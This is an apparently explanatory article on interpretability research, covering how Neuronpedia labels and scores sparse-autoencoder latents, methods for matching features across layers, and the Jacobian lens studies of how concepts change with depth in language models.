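For latent 75, the three highest-scoring tokens on Neuronpedia are "pheres", a Cyrillic fragment and a Chinese character. The most suppressed are "hole" and "inkle". None of these is obviously related to the label "atomic", but the label could still be correct, because the calculation covers only the direct path from layer 7 to the output. Most of the latent's effect may pass through the 28 layers in between.

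In other cases the list is informative. A latent in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "fast", "fastest" and "rapid". Its highest score is 0.24 and its lowest is −0.15, while the extremes for latent 75 are almost equal in magnitude, at 0.27 and −0.25. A direction with no particular relation to the output would tend to produce similar extremes on both sides, so a clear imbalance may indicate that the list is meaningful.

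Finally, a language model writes the label, and the site publishes the page at a fixed address made up of the model's name, the dictionary's name and the latent's number. Other people can then link to the latent, comment on it, add it to a shared list or embed its page in an article.

### How a language model writes the labels

There are too many latents, 5.9 million, to label by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method, which produced "atomic" using Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives the model the token on which the latent is most active in each example, with 24 tokens of text around it, and prompts it for a concise description. EleutherAI's open-source method has more intermediate steps. The model first lists a few interesting tokens, then describes what the examples have in common, then lists the tokens that the latent promotes, and finally writes the explanation.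 Its input also includes the strength of each activation.

A label based only on the tokens with the strongest activations can miss what a latent does. In an example from *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the site's older method, described latent 14110 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B as "citation numbers". But in every example, the token after the most active one was "8", so the latent seems to predict an 8. A latent in layer 21 had an old label that mixed locations, political words and code, although the tokens it promoted most were all cities.

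Lin's replacement method also shows the labelling model lists of the tokens that follow the strongest activations and the tokens that the latent promotes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* uses the top ten promoted tokens. The labels for the two latents became "say 8" and "cities". The promoted tokens alone would not have been enough to label the first latent, because none of them were related to the number 8. Lin expects the method to do worse on patterns that span longer stretches of text, because it relies on lists of tokens and asks for very short answers, but he had not found an example.

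Neuronpedia doesn't use the same labelling method at every layer. Lin ran the newer method, which includes promoted tokens, on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders. In Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia used this method to label latent 108316 in layer 25, but used a simpler one for latent 75 in layer 7 and latent 6460 in layer 19. Only the newer method looks for "say" labels, so if labels seem to change from topics in early layers to predicted words in late ones, part of the change may come from the labelling.

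Labels can also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia used newer reasoning models to replace many labels for the older Gemma Scope SAEs, so a label quoted in an earlier paper may no longer match the one on the site.

### Scoring a label

The usual way to check a label is to see whether it predicts the latent's activity on new text. McDougall and colleagues used a detection test like that of Paulo and colleagues, in which a language model has to pick out the texts that activate the latent. They also gave their labelling model texts on which the latent was inactive, so that it could rule out descriptions that were too broad. In the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, rarely active latents scored slightly higher than frequently active ones, while L0 and dictionary width had no significant effect.

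Simulation is an older and more detailed test, which OpenAI researchers developed for neurons in 2023. A language model reads the label and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a latent has activations of 0, 5, 0 and 0 on the words "an atomic clock ticks". The simulating model predicts 0, 4, 1 and 0 from the label "atomic", which has a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. It predicts 0, 4, 3 and 0 from the label "physics", and the correlation falls to 0.73. The broader label scores lower because it leads the model to predict more activity on "clock".

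Detection can miss this difference. If the inactive texts are a random sample, hardly any will be about physics, so "physics" may separate the two sets almost as well as "atomic". Distinguishing the labels would take inactive texts that are about physics but don't mention atoms. A high detection score therefore shows that a label names roughly the right topic, but not that it has the right breadth. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which presents EleutherAI's pipeline, introduces five scoring techniques. McDougall and colleagues note that there is still no agreed measure of the quality of a dictionary or its latents.

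Many public labels have no score. For example, Neuronpedia displays "No Scores" for the label "database" on latent 6460 in layer 19.

### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or missing

Two labelling models can give the same latent labels that differ in how general they are. For latent 9246 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia displays "phrases related to the act of searching or looking for something" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "instances of the word 'search' and its variations" from GPT-4o mini. If the first label is right, the latent should be active on "I was looking for my keys", but if the second is right, it shouldn't be. Running that sentence through GPT-2 small would give good evidence for one of the labels.

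General labels can be useless for a model with a narrow speciality. OpenAI trained a small transformer only on Python code, and standard labelling methods described its parts with phrases such as "snippets of code", which could describe almost any of them. Neuronpedia wrote a separate method for Python, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". *NeuronScope* (2026), a labelling method for neurons, starts with broad descriptions from high-activation examples, which language model agents then refine.

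Very short labels can be ambiguous. The label of latent 108316 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B is "a", which could mean the word, the letter or a prediction of either. In layer 7, both latent 16 on Neuronpedia and latent 130127 have the label "up", but one promotes the tokens "pch" and "Compensation" and the other promotes "porto" and "atism". They may respond to different uses of "up", such as a direction and part of a phrasal verb, but the labels don't show this.

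Other latents have no label. For latent 130125 in layer 7, Neuronpedia displays "No Explanations Found". Sometimes labels are missing only because they take time to produce. Neuronpedia was still generating labels for Gemma Scope 2 after McDougall and colleagues had made the weights available, and expected to finish by 26 January 2026.

These examples show ways that labels can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often labels fail, because most come from a site's own demonstrations or from individual pages, and none comes from a random sample of latents.

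### Searching by label and searching by text

"Search Explanations", one of Neuronpedia's two main searches, compares a query with the labels by meaning, so a search for "physicians" could find a latent labelled "doctors". Users can search the whole site or limit the search to one release, model or dictionary. The search uses only the labels, not the latents themselves, so its results depend on the quality of the labels, and it can't find latent 130125.

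In "Search via Inference", the user enters a text. The site runs it through the model and the chosen dictionaries, then returns the latents with the strongest activations. Because the search doesn't depend on labels, it can find unlabelled latents. It can also find latents that respond to something the user didn't think of.

Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes a variant that lists the most active latents for each token separately. By default, it ranks latents by the number of tokens on which they were active. For a text about the Magna Carta, the top latent was active on 14 tokens and had the label "historical references". Users can hide latents above a chosen density to remove those that are active on almost every token. They can also hide the marker at the start of a text, where activations can be large enough to obscure the rest. This variant covers only one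 dictionary at a time, so a single search can't show a text's activations across all the layers of a model.

A third way to explore a dictionary is to look at all its features at once. Hussein and colleagues placed 16,384 Gemma Scope features on a two-dimensional map using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, and had a language model name the clusters. Many of the features concerned programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code.

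### Testing and steering

The texts that activate a latent most strongly can be misleading, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* acknowledges, so each page can include a field where visitors enter their own text and see the activations. An API provides the same function, which lets a program run many tests. Lin used the API to test a latent in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to respond to words starting with "z", and found that it was active on all 427 such words from an English Scrabble list.

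This was a demanding test, because absorption often makes such general latents fail on particular words. But it covered only half of the claim, because Lin did not report testing words that start with other letters. A latent that responded to any rare word could also have passed.

Steering tests whether a latent affects the output. In the version that *Qwen-Scope* describes, the model's vector h changes to

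h′ = h + αd

where d is the latent's writing direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the latent. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen team ranked the latents by their activation on this answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. Hussein and colleagues describe another version, which changes the latent's activation inside the SAE and replaces the model's vector with the new reconstruction. This also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error, so the output may change even if the latent has no effect.

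All of this requires running the models on demand. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, software it built for this purpose. It can read and change a model's activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names in every supported model. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one recorded comparison on that model, a complete run was about seven times faster and produced the same output. Both figures are the developer's own measurements. Lin also reports checking the results for more than 50 models against other tools and finding errors in some of those tools.

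Visitors should avoid entering confidential text because Neuronpedia saves the activations from text searches and steering in its database to make shared links load quickly.

### Reading a search result

Neuronpedia's documentation gives an example of a text search on GPT-2 small, using SAEs on its residual stream. The query is a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The site first ranks the latents by their strongest activation anywhere in the sentence. When the user selects the tokens of "Great Expectations", the site re-ranks the latents by their total activation on those tokens. The first result is now a latent that is active on "Great". Ticking layers 2 and 4 limits the results to those layers.

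The reader can conclude that this latent was active on "Great" in this sentence, at the layer and strength shown. This measurement would hold even if the label were wrong, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the title of a novel. To test that, the reader could enter "We had a great meal" in the test field. If the latent is active there too, it probably responds to the word "great". If it is active only on book titles, it becomes more plausible that the model recognised the title.

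A single search result is far from enough to show that a latent is "essentially a detector" for a concept the model recognises, which is how Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature. It also doesn't show that the model used the latent to predict the next word. Showing that would require an intervention such as steering.

These SAEs read the residual stream, so a result from layer 4 may reflect something that an earlier layer added. Ranking results across layers by raw activation can also be misleading. McDougall and colleagues note that activation vectors can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers and locations. If a dictionary's activations grow with the size of these vectors, the ranking will favour layers with large vectors, even if the latents there are no more important.

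A missing search result is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. The latent may be above the density limit, or a more specific latent may be active in its place. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept even though a wider dictionary does.

Neither search connects a latent to its counterpart in the next layer. Each page lists the features most similar to a latent by cosine similarity, but those listed for latent 9246 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small are also from layer 8. If a latent in layer 7 and another in layer 8 are both labelled "research", a reader can't tell from the labels whether they represent the same feature. McDougall and colleagues hope Gemma Scope 2 will help solve open problems including how to match features across adjacent layers.

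## Matching features between one layer and the next

Suppose latent 4,012 in a layer 10 SAE and latent 907 in a layer 11 SAE are both labeled "research". Their labels and index numbers don't show whether they represent the same feature. To claim that a feature persists from one layer to the next, researchers need a rule for scoring pairs of latents and usually a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Different rules and thresholds can give completely different results.

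### Comparing directions and comparing activity

The cheapest rule compares writing directions. If d_i is the direction of latent i in layer 10 and d_j that of latent j in layer 11, both scaled to length 1, the score is their cosine similarity:

s(i, j) = d_i · d_j

For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96. The rule needs no text, and it suits the residual stream, where directions persist from layer to layer. It fails if the model moves a feature to a different direction, and Lindsey and colleagues found evidence with a crosscoder that this often happens over many layers. The rule also requires vectors of the same kind. The published attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B read vectors with 2,048 entries, so researchers can't compare their directions with those of the residual stream, which have 2,304.

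A second rule multiplies the writing direction in layer 10 by the reading direction e_j in layer 11:

link(i, j) = e_j · d_i

The virtual weight between two latents is the dot product of the earlier latent's writing direction and the later latent's reading direction. For SAEs, matching latents by virtual weight tends to agree with matching them by the cosine similarity of their writing directions, because a latent's reading and writing directions are usually similar. For transcoders, the two methods can differ. Suppose a latent in layer 10 writes (1, 0) for Paris, and a latent in layer 11 reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1) for France. Their virtual weight is 1, but the cosine similarity of their writing directions is 0, because the Paris latent feeds into the France latent but the two write different things.

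The third rule runs the model on a large body of text and compares when the latents are active. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for every pair of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, about 6 billion pairs, on 10 million tokens. They calculated the correlation of the activations and three simpler measures. Suppose latent 4,012 is active on 100 tokens and latent 907 on 50 of the same tokens and no others:

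- Jaccard similarity, the tokens on which both are active divided by those on which at least one is, is 50/100 = 0.5.
- Necessity, the share of latent 907's tokens on which latent 4,012 is also active, is 50/50 = 1.
- Sufficiency, the share of latent 4,012's tokens on which latent 907 is also active, is 50/100 = 0.5.

High necessity with low sufficiency suggests that the later latent is a more specific version of the earlier one. When two earlier latents both have high necessity for a later one, the later latent resembles an AND gate. In one case, a layer 2 latent for Estonia was active almost only when two layer 1 latents were both active, one for Baltic places and one for names connected with Estonia.

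This sample has too few examples of the rarest latents to estimate their correlations reliably. High correlation is also weak evidence that an earlier latent affects a later one. When Balcells and colleagues switched off the earlier latent, the effect on the later one was only weakly related to the correlation between the two.

Comparing two latents by direction can give the opposite result from comparing them by activity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have a cosine similarity of 1 and never be active together, or a cosine similarity of 0 and always be active together. The first can happen if one latent responds to Paris in English text, another responds to Paris in French text, and both write the same direction. The second can happen if the latents respond to two different properties that always occur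 on the same tokens.

### One-to-one assignment

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treated matching as a problem for the whole dictionary. They assumed that two layers contain roughly the same features in a different order and looked for the reordering P, which pairs each latent i in one layer with exactly one latent P(i) in the next, that minimises

Σ ‖d_i − d_P(i)‖²

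If all directions have length 1, this is the same as maximising the total cosine similarity. Suppose latent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with latent A and 0.8 with latent B, while latent 2 has a similarity of 0.85 with A and 0.1 with B. Both match A best, but a one-to-one assignment can give A to only one of them. It pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, which totals 1.65, because pairing 1 with A and 2 with B totals only 1.0. Latent 1 therefore doesn't get its best match. The method also assigns a match to a latent that has no true counterpart.

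Balagansky and colleagues also took account of scale, because the vectors in the residual stream grow with depth. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, and the thresholds θ grow with the vectors. They divided each latent's reading direction by its threshold and multiplied its writing direction by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. They call this folding. After folding, the squared distance between two unit directions becomes

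θ_i² + θ_j² − 2θ_iθ_j (d_i · d_j)

Every latent appears in exactly one pair, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total for every assignment. Only the last term depends on the assignment, and it gives more weight to pairs with high thresholds.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. GPT-4o mini compared the Neuronpedia labels of matched latents and judged whether they had the same meaning. Folding improved the matches. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, but the share rose after layer 10. For latents traced from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

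The failure in early layers may be partly due to the SAEs, whose L0 ranged from 59 to 141 in the first five layers. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 gave better results. The labels may also be less accurate in early layers, since matched latents there still tended to be active together more often than expected from their labels.

Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, reordered the latents and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced accuracy only a little. But using the earlier layer's SAE reconstruction without any matching worked about as well in later layers and better in early ones. The result therefore mainly shows that a single late layer changes the residual stream only slightly, and is weak evidence that the individual matches are right.

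### Tracing a feature back to its source

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one requirement. They matched each latent to the one with the highest cosine similarity in the other layer, even if other latents had the same match. In a test on layers 14 and 15, this rule predicted the next layer's vector better than the one-to-one assignment.

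To find out where a feature in a layer's residual stream came from, they search three SAEs: one on the previous layer's residual stream, one on the current MLP's output and one on the current attention output. The highest similarities in the three places suggest an origin:

| Match in previous residual stream | Match in MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
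| High | High | Carried over and changed in this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating the search layer by layer produces a flow graph. For a layer 24 latent about particle physics in Gemma 2 2B, the graph starts with vague scientific terms. In layer 7, the match with the previous residual stream is only 0.30, while the match with an MLP latent for datasets and classification is 0.82. Laptev and colleagues consider this feature changed rather than new. The table could also class it as new if 0.30 counts as a low match, because they set the boundary between high and low separately for each layer. In one of their steering experiments, they ended graphs wherever the match with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5. That rule would have cut the particle physics graph in layer 7 and again in layer 17, where the match is 0.48.

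Researchers checked the matches against activity on web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. They grouped active features by which of their three matches were active on the same token. Similarity scores generally differed between the groups as expected, but the largest group was features with no active match. A feature could also belong to different groups in different contexts, so one flow graph can't describe all its occurrences.

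In a causal test, they removed a matched latent's contribution and checked whether the feature still became active. Removing the closest match was more effective at switching the feature off than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. As in tests of attribution graphs, part of this effect is automatic. They usually had to remove all the active matches to switch the feature off.

Flow graphs also helped with steering. To suppress scientific topics, the researchers started with ten features from Neuronpedia and added their matches in other layers. In a test on a single prompt, changing the larger set suppressed the topic better than changing the original ten, according to GPT-4o mini's ratings of topic and coherence. When the researchers promoted a topic instead, changing features in several layers strengthened it but often made the text less coherent.

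### When a split looks like a disappearance

The two approaches give different results for how many features are new at each layer. With a correlation threshold of 0.95, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the features in GPT-2 small appeared or disappeared at each layer, and that this share rose to 80% in later layers. Laptev and colleagues found that new features become rarer in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. The studies used different models and dictionaries, but their rules for matching features may also contribute to the difference.

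Suppose layer 10 has one latent for Paris, and the layer 11 SAE divides its tokens between an English and a French version. The English latent accounts for 64% of the original latent's squared activation and the French one for 36%. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the two latents' activity similarities with the original are √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.36 = 0.6. (Their measure doesn't subtract the averages, which makes little difference for rare latents.) With a threshold of 0.95, neither latent matches the original, so one feature is counted as disappearing and two as appearing, although the model has not changed anything.

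Their alternative uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the quantity is each latent's share of the squared activation, and the penalty is larger for moving it between dissimilar latents. In the Paris example, the method assigns 64% of the original latent to the English version and 36% to the French one. Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points. The version based on activity needs only the same text for both dictionaries, so it should also work between layers, but they did not test this.

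Other comparisons between separately trained SAEs suggest that a high score is evidence of a real match but doesn't guarantee one. *Position* (2025) found that latents with more similar directions also tend to have more similar labels. But *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested matches causally in the vision model DINOv2 and found that 208 of 512 strong matches failed at one layer. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, so matching does find real similarities. Matches between different layers may be even less reliable, since the model has done some computation in between.

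### Training each layer to predict the next

These methods all look for matches between dictionaries whose training did not encourage them to match. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) make matching part of the training in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. Their method, S2S, gives each layer an encoder that takes the incoming residual stream and a decoder that predicts the residual stream after the layer. S2S therefore imitates the whole layer, including attention, rather than just the MLP. But its input is only one token's vector, so it has no direct access to what attention brings in from other tokens.

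Training has two phases:

1. Each layer learns to predict the next layer's residual stream with 64 active latents. The last layer learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
2. The number of active latents falls to 32, and training proceeds backwards from the last layer. The next layer's encoder, now fixed, converts the predicted vector into a list of active latents. Training minimises the squared difference between this list and the one the same encoder computes from the true vector.

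To measure how well the layers match, Kaneko and colleagues calculate the link e_j · d_i from every latent i to every latent j in the next layer. All the links together form the correspondence matrix. They then take absolute values and divide each latent's links by their sum. If a latent has links of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective number of targets is the exponential of the entropy:

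exp(−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1) = exp(1.09) ≈ 3.0

The latent has four links, but they are about as concentrated as three equal links. The measure would be 4 for four equal links and 1 for a single link. A second measure, the top-5 share, is the sum of the five largest shares. Neither measure depends on whether a link is positive or negative.

Kaneko and colleagues trained S2S and seven other methods on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives most of the results for GPT-2 Large. The end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output, and the shared-encoder method uses the same encoder at every layer. Predictability (R²) measures how well one layer's encoder readings predict those of the next layer on new text.

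| Method | Top-5 share | Effective targets | Predictability (R²) | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.231 | 45.1 | 0.313 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.089 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 30.2 | 0.361 | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.125 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 26.8 | 0.345 | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.191 |
| CLT | 0.344 | 24.1 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 21.9 | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.175 |
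| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 51.2 | 0.286 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.079 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 13.2 | 0.600 | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.229 |

S2S had the most concentrated links in all eight models. Kaneko and colleagues warn that these scores overlap with the training objective and so can't establish interpretability by themselves. The top-5 share is also easy to raise. In one control, they trained a direct map from one layer's latents to the next, and its share averaged 0.766 across the eight models, compared with 0.537 for S2S. But the map's predictability was only 0.309, compared with 0.587 for S2S and 0.323 for passing the residual stream on unchanged. Extra training wasn't the reason for S2S's concentrated links. On GPT-2 Large, a version with the same second phase but the original dense target had a top-5 share of only 0.314.

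The shares are also surprisingly high given their definition. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions, and each layer's dictionary has 20,480 latents. Two random unit vectors in that space have an average absolute dot product of about 0.022, so the links to unrelated latents should add up to roughly 450. Even five perfect matches would then make up only about 1% of the total, not 23% or 55%. This estimate is rough because trained directions aren't random and their lengths vary, but the gap is too large to treat the effective number as a literal count of targets.

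Kaneko and colleagues regard steering and removal as the main independent evidence. For steering, they calculated the average difference in each latent's activation between positive and negative texts, or between true and false answers, and added a multiple of it at every layer. They adjusted the strength so that each method changed the output probabilities by the same amount. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12. The truthfulness gain for GPT-2 Large, almost 50 percentage points if read as accuracy, is remarkable for such a small model, but it comes from 163 test questions and needs independent confirmation.

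The removal test set the most active latents to zero and measured the additional change in the output probabilities. Across the eight models, the change averaged 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for the end-to-end SAE, although the end-to-end SAE did better on Pythia 160M. These tests show that the latents affect the output, but not that a particular latent in one layer corresponds to its supposed successor in the next.

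The more direct evidence for individual matches is limited to GPT-2 Large. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. For 50 random latents per method, one language model described each latent and its strongest target, and a second judged whether the two descriptions expressed the same concept. The second model judged that they did in 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. Kaneko and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and have not causally traced a feature through every layer. S2S can't match features in existing public suites because it has to train its own dictionaries.

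### One vocabulary for several layers

If every layer used the same dictionary, latent 4,012 would mean the same thing throughout and matching would be unnecessary. Crosscoders come close to this but keep separate reading and writing directions for each layer. A fully shared SAE uses the same directions everywhere, so it can't accommodate features that rotate between layers or exist only in some of them. Kaneko and colleagues tested a shared encoder that allowed different writing directions, but it still had the lowest scores in their table. They attribute this to the compromises a single encoder has to make between layers. Sharing a number therefore doesn't ensure that latents play the same role in each layer.

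*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) presents CLVQ-VAE, a method that assigns vectors from a lower layer to entries in a learned codebook and uses those entries to predict the activations of a higher layer. Garg, Yu and Sajjad, in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, aim to combine near-synonyms such as "great", "awesome" and "superb" into one concept of praise, where an SAE might have several latents.

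The paper tested the method on four language models, using three datasets covering sentiment, toxicity and news topics. Removing the concepts the method identified lowered the accuracy of a probe, a separate classifier trained on the model's activations, by up to 93.2%. Garg and colleagues describe this as a fall in the model's own accuracy, which would be a stronger result. People who saw only a word cloud of a concept guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from a clustering method.

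The codebook is easier to read because each vector is assigned a single entry, but a single entry can't list several properties of a token separately. An SAE can have one latent for Paris, one for French text and one for a question active on the same token. A codebook would need a separate entry for that combination or leave out some of the properties. The codebook also links only a lower layer to a higher one, so it doesn't show at which layer between them the concept formed.

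## How the concepts a model represents change with depth

Matching latents between neighbouring layers only partly tests the common summary that a language model's early layers handle words, its middle layers handle concepts and its late layers prepare the output. Between layers, a concept can appear or disappear, move to a new direction, or stay in place while the whole set of concepts rearranges around it. Each of these changes needs its own measurement.

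Suppose a model represents Paris as (1, 0), London as (0.8, 0.6) and lemon as (0, 1) at layer 10, and by layer 15 has rotated all three by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Both layers represent the same concepts, but each concept's new direction has a cosine similarity of 0 with its old one. The similarities between concepts are unchanged: 0.8 for Paris and London, 0.6 for London and lemon, and 0 for Paris and lemon. A list of labelled latents would show no change, but matching latents by writing direction would fail to pair any concept with itself across the two layers.

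### Counting the layers at which a latent is active

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), an early attempt to measure how many layers features persist through, trains a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer. The paper found that this SAE reconstructs the vectors about as well as separate SAEs do. Each latent has the same directions at every layer, so researchers can count the layers at which it is active. Over a large sample of tokens, latents tended to be active at several layers. This tendency was stronger in larger models, whose neighbouring layers also have more similar vectors, and in dictionaries with more latents.

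The number of layers at which a latent is active is weak evidence of persistence. A latent that is active at layer 4 on one token and at layer 9 on another counts as active at two layers, even though nothing persisted from one to the other. The count also depends on dictionary size, since adding latents to the SAE changes it without changing the model. Later work on crosscoders, described above, found that latents that write to eight layers often depend on only one or two of them.

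### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way of reading layers without training a dictionary, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens gives a ranked list of words that each layer's vector tends to make the model say, now or later in the text.

The J-lens corrects an older method, the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer vector by the unembedding matrix W_U as if the vector came from the last layer. The logit lens works only if the middle layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose W_U has the row (0, 1) for "Mars" and (1, 0) for "valea", and layer 12 represents Mars as (2, 0). The logit lens then gives "valea" a score of 2 and "Mars" a score of 0. If later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) on average, the J-lens applies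 that change before multiplying by W_U, so the vector becomes (0, 2) and "Mars" scores 2.

The Jacobian matrix J supplies the correction. For layer ℓ it is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ on token t shifts the final layer's vector on the same token or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. Averaging removes the effects of how a particular prompt uses a concept and keeps the general tendency to mention that concept. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary.

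A third method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. The three methods decode the same vectors differently across layers. For a prompt whose answer is "red", with Mars as the intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found the top tokens below in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

| Method | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
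|---|---|
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from any information in a layer, so it can output the answer before the model has computed it. Someone using only the tuned lens would conclude that the model had the answer a third of the way through its layers, which could be wrong. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from a constant term that does not depend on the input.

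### Where readable content begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found a middle band, from about layer 38 to layer 92, in which the top tokens name ideas related to the task. They measured all three kinds of change.

| Measurement | Before the band | Within the band | After the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: J-lens vectors active above chance | Near 0 | About 25 | – |
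| Presence: top tokens match the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steep rise |
| Direction: cosine with the token's output direction | Near 0 | About 0.7 after the first 20 layers | Near 1 |
| Geometry: share of dimensions the J-lens vectors span | Small | Most | Rises again |

To test the geometry more directly, the researchers compared the pairwise similarities among J-lens vectors at each layer with those at every other layer, as in the example of Paris, London and lemon. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a short end. Sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and some models change more gradually.

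All these figures depend on the lens, which may fail in early layers. There the J-lens vectors occupy a small subspace, and the average derivative has to summarise a long stretch of computation. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers lack content the model could put into words or hold it in a form the lens misses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens is derived from the model's own local behaviour rather than trained on a decoding task, so its failures can be informative about the architecture.

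To check the boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted mixture of the starting vectors of two country names. They then measured where each layer's vector lay on the line between the vectors produced by the two pure names. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the vector's position in early layers changed roughly in proportion to the weighting. From about layer 38, the vector sat near one country or the other and switched abruptly when the weighting crossed some threshold.

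This is evidence of a real change about a third of the way through the model. The change is gradual, though, with most of the sharpening between layers 21 and 42. The evidence covers only country names, measured on the ambiguous word itself.

### Does the model use what the lens finds?

The J-lens measures effects on words, so its top tokens should relate somewhat to what the model says, but they can also reveal steps the model never mentions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values without changing anything else in the stream. The model's answer changed to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

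On 50 such two-step prompts, swapping the hidden step for another of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model represents the animal before the number of legs. If the hidden-step swaps worked because the "spider" vector already contained some "8", swapping the answers directly should work at the same depth.

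Arithmetic shows this order in more detail. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list in Claude Opus 4.5 at around layer 71. The next result, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. In activation-patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the result.

A concept can also have different effects at different depths. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as France, and asked the model either to name it or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the "France" vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the first task, but made the model say "France" about five times as often when asked to name something else. Labeling the vector "France" at both depths would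 hide this difference.

In a test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 exchanges made the right new answer the most likely one. Of the 48 country exchanges, 42 succeeded, while none of the number exchanges did. The model may handle small numbers outside the band's readable content, or it may represent them in directions that don't align with the number tokens.

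### A shared middle for several languages

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Middle layers showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the English vectors for those of "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

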